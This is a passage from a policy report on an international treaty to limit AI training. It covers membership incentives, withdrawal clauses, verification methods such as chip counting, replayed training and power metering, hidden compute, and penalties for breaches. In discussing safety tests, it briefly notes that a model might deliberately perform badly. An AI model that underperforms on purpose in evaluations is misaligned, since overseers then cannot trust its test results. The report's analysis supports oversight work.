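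The strongest objection to a Security Council resolution on AI is that fifteen governments would make law for the other 178 UN members, which would have no vote. Pakistan, then a member of the Council, raised this concern in the debate on resolution 1540, although it voted in favour. Lawmaking by the Council is easier to defend for an urgent rule against terrorism than for a decision about how much risk the whole world should accept from AI.

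### Why states would join

A few leading states could agree faster than the whole world. But AI accidents may harm people in other states, so Baker thinks a small agreement would lack legitimacy and might not last. Its founders could open it to every state that accepted the rules and promise to seek a global treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union made such a promise in their 1990 agreement on chemical weapons, and the global Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993.

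States also need a reason to join, since each may gain by leaving the precautions to others. The AI proposals use several penalties and rewards:

- **Chips.** The MIRI draft allows members to trade AI chips under supervision but normally forbids sales to outsiders. Belfield notes that chips quickly become outdated, so a country could not escape such a penalty for long by stockpiling them.
- **Markets.** Villalobos and Maas suggest that members could make access to their markets depend on meeting the treaty's standards.
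- **Access to AI.** Baker suggests giving members the use of the most advanced systems for public services and economic development.

Withholding chips is a strong penalty for a country that imports all its chips. It is weaker against China, which makes some of its own, and against the United States, whose companies design most of the world's supply. For each of those two countries, the best reward is probably that the other also shows restraint.

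A country without a developer of advanced AI would give up little by accepting a limit on training. No Kenyan company, for example, could afford to train a model near the frontier today. But Kenya would still have new duties. Under the MIRI draft, it would have to declare three ordinary AI servers in one building (24 H100 chips in total) and open them to inspectors. Under Belfield's plan, it would have to meet the agency's standards before it could import large quantities of the newest chips, and it would probably need money and training to meet them.

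Belfield accepts that critics may see the same unfair division as in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, between states that are allowed to have a dangerous technology and states that are not. Countries that import many chips but have no strong AI regulator, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, might especially resent the rules.

Sharing the profits from AI could make a treaty more attractive. Cass-Beggs and colleagues argue that companies and governments will accept this more readily before the profits exist. They mention a "windfall clause", in which AI companies promise to give away their profits above a very high level, such as 1 percent of the world economy, or more than $1 trillion a year. The promise costs companies little now, but they will have a strong reason to break it once it becomes expensive, so it would need to be legally binding.

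Sharing the technology itself can be dangerous. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. With AI, members could let a health ministry use a model over the internet without giving it the weights. This would be safer, but the supplier could cut off the ministry's access at any time.

### When the limits should end

A strict limit on AI could become unnecessary after advances in safety or useless after advances in training. Finke examined the exit terms of eight earlier agreements to see how a treaty limiting AI might end.

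| Agreement | Planned duration | Notice required to leave | Withdrawals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | To the end of 1936, then until a party ended it | 2 years | Japan gave notice in 1934, which ended the treaty |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years, later made indefinite | 3 months | North Korea in 2003, disputed |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | 3 months | None |
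| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | 6 months | United States in 2002 |
| Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on ozone (1985, 1987) | No end date | 1 year, after the first 4 years | None |
| Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (1991) | 15 years, with possible 5-year extensions | 6 months | None |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | No end date | 1 year, after the first 3 years | United States, twice |
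| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Unlimited | 12 months | None |

(Finke gives the Non-Proliferation Treaty's notice period as six months, but the treaty's Article X sets it at three.)

Finke found that none of the eight treaties contains criteria for deciding that it has achieved its goal and can end. They deal mainly with states that want to leave early. Several let a country leave if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and North Korea used one to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

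The MIRI draft has no end date either. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions after researchers had solved alignment problems for years and experts agreed that the methods worked, but the treaty text does not include these conditions. A member could leave with twelve months' notice, during which it would have to hand over or disable its larger groups of chips. A government that wanted to build superintelligence would be unlikely to do this willingly, and the others might then have to choose between using force and letting it go ahead.

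Finke considered several conditions for relaxing a limit on computing power:

- A fixed date is easy to check but gives no information about whether AI has become safer.
- A period without serious AI accidents is weak evidence, because models developed under the limit may be much less dangerous than the ones that would follow. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could also cause an accident on purpose.
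- Progress in safety research and in society's readiness is the most accurate measure, but governments and experts may disagree about how much progress is enough.

Since nobody can yet write a good condition for relaxing a limit on AI, Finke recommends a limit that starts immediately and lasts five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it, covering catastrophic misuse, severe disruption of society and AI that escapes control. If the members had not agreed on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

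Members could also leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke imagines that China and all NATO members, including the United States, have joined, and that an outsider has just obtained enough chips to train a model at the treaty's limit. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so with a longer notice period, members might still be bound by the limit when the outsider caught up. Four months is fairly short, as about seven in ten of the 86 agreements in an earlier study required longer notice. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

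A short notice period also helps a member that wants to leave for a worse reason. If it already had the chips and data centres, it could prepare during the four months and start training as soon as they ended, leaving the other members little time to change its mind. Twelve months would give them longer, but a government that feared an outsider might then break the treaty instead of waiting.

The five-year term has a similar problem. If the United States wanted an extension and China did not, the limit would end, even if AI were no safer. Companies that expected this could spend the fifth year preparing for a race. Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, either country could keep the limit indefinitely by refusing to change it. Keeping an unnecessary limit could delay better medicine by years, but ending a necessary one too early could cause irreversible harm. Finke suggests that a chosen group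 of members could approve the next phase if unanimity seemed unlikely. This would make a deadlock less likely, but countries outside the group would have no say in how much risk they faced.

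## Could states check that others comply?

A government that accepts a limit on AI gives up something valuable, and it may get nothing in return if its rival cheats in secret. Suppose the United States and China both promise to keep training runs below a certain size. If neither can see what the other is doing, each has to worry that only it is keeping the promise, and may start cheating for that reason alone. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, notes that whether AI agreements are politically feasible can depend on whether states can verify them. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification could let the two countries cooperate on a wider range of risks.

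Missiles are fairly easy to check because they are large and satellites can photograph their launch sites. After a 1987 treaty banned a class of them, American inspectors stationed outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk checked vehicles big enough to carry a banned missile. An AI model, by contrast, can be copied in minutes for almost nothing, and chips look the same from outside whether they are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. An inspector who looked closely enough to tell the difference might also see the files that the developer most wants to keep secret.

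### A limit on training, step by step

Suppose the two countries agree that nobody may use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. An Nvidia H100 chip at full speed does about 9 × 10^19 operations a day, so a run at the limit takes about 1.1 million chip-days, for example 11,000 chips for 100 days.

Companies with large numbers of AI chips would start by declaring where the chips are and what they have been used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, proposes that companies also declare their models, data and code, through technology that keeps the contents confidential.

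Inspectors would then visit the data centres, count the chips and compare a random sample with the register. They would also install cameras to check that nobody moved chips in or out between visits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that this could be ready in less than a year if governments allowed access. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections as usable now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

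Counting chips shows only how much computing a company could do. If inspectors find 20,000 chips, the company had 2 million chip-days available over 100 days, far more than a forbidden training run needs. If the company says it spent half of those chip-days answering customers' questions and the other half training smaller models, inspectors can't confirm that from the count.

To support the claim about training, the company provides a record containing the data, the code and copies of the model saved at intervals. Inspectors choose a few intervals at random and repeat the training from one saved copy to the next. If their results are close enough to the company's, the company probably did the work it declared. Repeating a few intervals takes far less computing power than the original run. However, a company might be able to invent a record that passes, and researchers are still working on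 tests that would rule this out.

In the last step, called compute accounting, inspectors add up the chip-days they have confirmed and check whether the rest would be enough for a forbidden run. If they have confirmed 1.2 million of 2 million chip-days, the remaining 0.8 million are too few, but 1.2 million unconfirmed chip-days would be enough.

This works less well for a whole country, because a developer can increasingly spread one training run over several data centres. A country with a million H100s has 100 million chip-days in 100 days, and a forbidden run needs only about 1 percent of that. Inspectors would have to account for nearly 99 percent of the country's chip time to rule out such a run.

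Power meters could help, since every operation uses electricity, but recent measurements suggest that they are not precise enough. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested how much work a dishonest operator could hide from a meter on an older Nvidia chip, the A100. From power readings alone, inspectors could not rule out hidden work larger than the chip's entire capacity for declared work. When inspectors could also repeat the declared work under the conditions they had observed, the margin for hidden work fell to about 6 percent in the best case. That would still leave a country with a million H100s room for five forbidden runs. Every step of the calculation assumes conditions that favour the cheat, so the true margin may be smaller, but meters alone could not enforce this limit.

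Scher and Thiergart think restricting the connections between chips is more promising. Large training runs need thousands of chips that constantly exchange large amounts of data, while a small group of chips can answer customers' questions on its own. Inspectors could therefore allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips and only slow ones between groups. They would check the cables and cameras without reading any code, and Scher and Thiergart think this could also be ready within a year. The restriction would hinder some lawful work, such as producing video. It would also stop working if researchers found ways to train large models over slow connections.

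### What inspectors would learn about secrets

The number and location of a company's chips are sensitive, but the United States and the Soviet Union shared comparable information when they told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Training records are much harder to share, because they contain the model's weights and the methods behind it. A rival that copied them would not need to train the model.

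Baker and colleagues propose a small computing centre that both sides secure. The inspecting country would supply and operate the computers so that it could trust the results. The inspected country would control the building and check everything that left it. It could bring its secrets into the centre, and the only output might be a "pass" or "fail". Limiting the output in this way would also avoid a problem from the earlier model of an AI race, in which developers took more risks once they knew who was ahead.

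Another method is confidential computing, a chip feature that runs an approved program on encrypted data and is meant to stop even the chip's owner from reading it. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic. But Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 weaknesses in its own and a competitor's versions of this and related technology. An intelligence service that possesses the chip may be able to break the protection on a model, even if the same feature would protect a bank from ordinary criminals.

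### How the two main studies differ

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and described six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check an agreement from beginning to end. Scher and Thiergart, who work at MIRI, instead collected more than a hundred separate tools and estimated how long each would take to prepare. The table sets the six layers beside the estimates for the most similar tools.

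| Layer | What it could detect | Time to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Which programs and models a chip has run | 3 to 5 years |
| Devices that record data passing between chips | Work that does not match the declaration | 2 to 5 years |
| Power meters and other sensors, with repeated training | False records, and more work than a company declared | 1 to 5 years |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any breach that an employee knows about and reports | Under 1 year |
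| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between employees' accounts | Under 1 year |
| National intelligence agencies | Secret projects, even without the other state's help | Already in use |

The two studies agree that the methods available soonest rely on people and physical access. Scher and Thiergart emphasise that governments can often make up for missing technology by letting inspectors see more. For example, an inspector who can read a company's code doesn't need a special chip to find out what it does. The difficulty is political, since few governments would want a rival's inspectors reading their companies' code.

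The studies disagree about the value of simple measurements that separate training from other work. Scher and Thiergart see limits on connections as one of the best options if states need an agreement soon. Baker and colleagues treat such classification only as a supplement. It can show that chips are not training a large model, but it cannot show whether a permitted model passed its safety tests.

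The most thorough technical layer could also be the most expensive. If the security features in existing chips proved faulty, states might have to replace the chips. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. External devices could work with the chips already in use, but a precise check might need one for every chip, so millions in total. Research has received much less money. Baker and colleagues mention grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for one leading approach, a secure processor that monitors the chip next to it.

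Several layers of verification together are more likely to detect a breach than any one alone. If each of the six had a 20 percent chance of doing so, and the chances were independent, at least one would detect the breach 74 percent of the time. In practice the layers are not fully independent, because a small group of loyal staff could defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

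AI is weakening the layers that depend on people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini listed 1,254. A government would struggle to keep that many people quiet. But models now do most of the programming at the leading companies, so a secret project may need far fewer people than it did when the two studies appeared.

Work from 2026 has brought the technical layers somewhat closer to use:

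- *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes a system for rival states that they could quickly add to existing data centres.
- *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record the data entering and leaving a group of AI chips without a processor that both sides have to trust.
- A hardware company is building a pilot system for repeating declared work, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*.

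None of these is yet a tested system that rival governments have agreed to use. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to begin preparing one.

### Computers that nobody declared

All of these checks on data centres assume that inspectors know where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined eight proposals for controlling AI hardware and concluded that the search for hidden chips would fail first. How much this matters depends on where states set the limit. The table combines their findings on visibility with the time a hidden group of H100s would need, at full speed, to reach two limits. Real training runs usually take two or three times as long.

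| Hidden chips | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^26 operations | How visible the site is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 months | 31 years | Fits in a shipping container |
| 1,000 | 11 days | 3 years | Has cooling equipment like a hospital's |
| 10,000 | 1 day | 4 months | Usually detectable by satellite |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 11 days | Difficult to conceal |

A limit of 10^26 is therefore much easier to check than the limit of 10^24 in the MIRI draft. To break the higher limit within a few months, a state would need a site that satellites can usually find, while a single container could break the lower one. But the evidence on satellites is thin. It comes mainly from one computer program, which recognised every data centre in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts and missed all four that used less. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that inspectors could not rule out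 a site with even 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a government actively hid it.

Baker and colleagues, like Scher and Thiergart, would rather track chips than search for data centres. New chips are easier to track than existing ones. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than twenty factories that make the most advanced chips, and inspectors could follow each chip from there to a declared data centre.

Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the others, but roughly a million would remain unaccounted for. Most of these are probably scattered among ordinary businesses, but 1 percent of them in one place could complete a forbidden run in about four months.

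### Better methods, old models and rules about behaviour

A fixed limit catches less as training becomes more efficient. At the rate the MIRI draft assumes, a developer could match today's 10^26 run with about 10^25 operations after two years, and a hidden site with 10,000 chips would need 12 days instead of four months. States could lower the limit, but they would then have to find smaller sites. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could permanently stop a particular ability from spreading. They see verification as a way to delay the spread while governments prepare defences.

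A limit on training also does not affect models that people have already downloaded, which can run on a few chips. Baker and colleagues leave such small uses out of most of their system, partly because checking them would mean monitoring ordinary people's computers.

Rules about behaviour need different evidence. If a treaty required developers to test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, inspectors would have to confirm that the developer released the same model it tested. They could do this by comparing digital fingerprints, short codes that change if anyone alters the model's files. Scher and Thiergart consider this problem nearly solved in theory, though current chips may not be secure enough for use between rivals. Inspectors would find it harder to judge whether the test was any good. A developer could choose easy questions, or the model might deliberately perform badly.

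Counting chips would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI was not hiding a training run. To check compliance with a rule on isolating dangerous tests, states would need inspectors who understood the tests, or employees who could safely report warnings such as the security alert of 27 June.

### What follows a breach

Detection deters a government only if a penalty follows. A penalty *P* with a probability of detection *p* deters a breach when *p* × *P* exceeds the gain from the breach. In the earlier four-state example, where a state gained 2 by abstaining, the penalty would have to exceed 10 if the chance of detection were one in five.

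The value of *p* depends on the weakest check, because a careful cheat looks for the method that inspectors are least likely to notice. Suppose inspectors would detect a forbidden run 90 percent of the time in a declared data centre but only 20 percent of the time in a hidden one. The cheat would use the hidden one, so the penalty would have to be more than five times the gain to deter cheating, even if the declared data centre had better cameras.

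A government that expected a forbidden AI model to give it a decisive military advantage might accept almost any trade sanction to build it. An agreement would then hold only if the government also feared losing control of the model, or expected its rival to respond by building one too.

Inspections could also come too late. A site with 100,000 H100s could complete a training run at the limit in 11 days, perhaps before the next inspection. Inspectors might then prove the breach, but the model would already exist, and nobody could be sure that the offender had deleted every copy.

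The verification studies contain little about penalties. Koopmanschap and Barten do not specify a response to a breach, and Scher and Thiergart exclude enforcement from their survey. Baker and colleagues list some options, including sanctions, export controls and ending the sharing of AI's benefits. They hope these would deter breaches and never have to be used, since most would hurt both sides.

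The evidence will often be unclear. A high electricity reading might come from a secret training run or a faulty cooling system. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate more closely, and demand a temporary shutdown only if doubts remain. The parties could treat a refusal to cooperate as a breach in itself. They would also have to decide whether a company had acted alone. A host government that quickly reported the company's breach would look less complicit than one that waited for foreign inspectors to find it.

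Cutting off a country's chip supply would take time to have an effect, because the chips it already has would keep working. Trade restrictions could take effect sooner and cover many more goods, but governments might hesitate to impose them unless the treaty fixed the penalty in advance.

States could also refer a breach to the UN Security Council, but the United States or China could veto any measure against itself. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran offers a partial way around this. Under a Council resolution, UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not block their return. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the following month, although Russia and China disputed the legality of this. An AI treaty could use a similar rule, but the United States and China would have to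 agree in advance to penalties that might apply to them.

If one of those two countries broke the agreement, the other would most likely stop complying too. This threat is credible because neither would want to hold back alone, but it is crude, because carrying it out would restart the race that the agreement was meant to prevent. A smaller penalty would make the offender switch off some of its data centres for a fixed period. Inspectors could check this with today's technology, because they would only need to confirm that the chips had no power.
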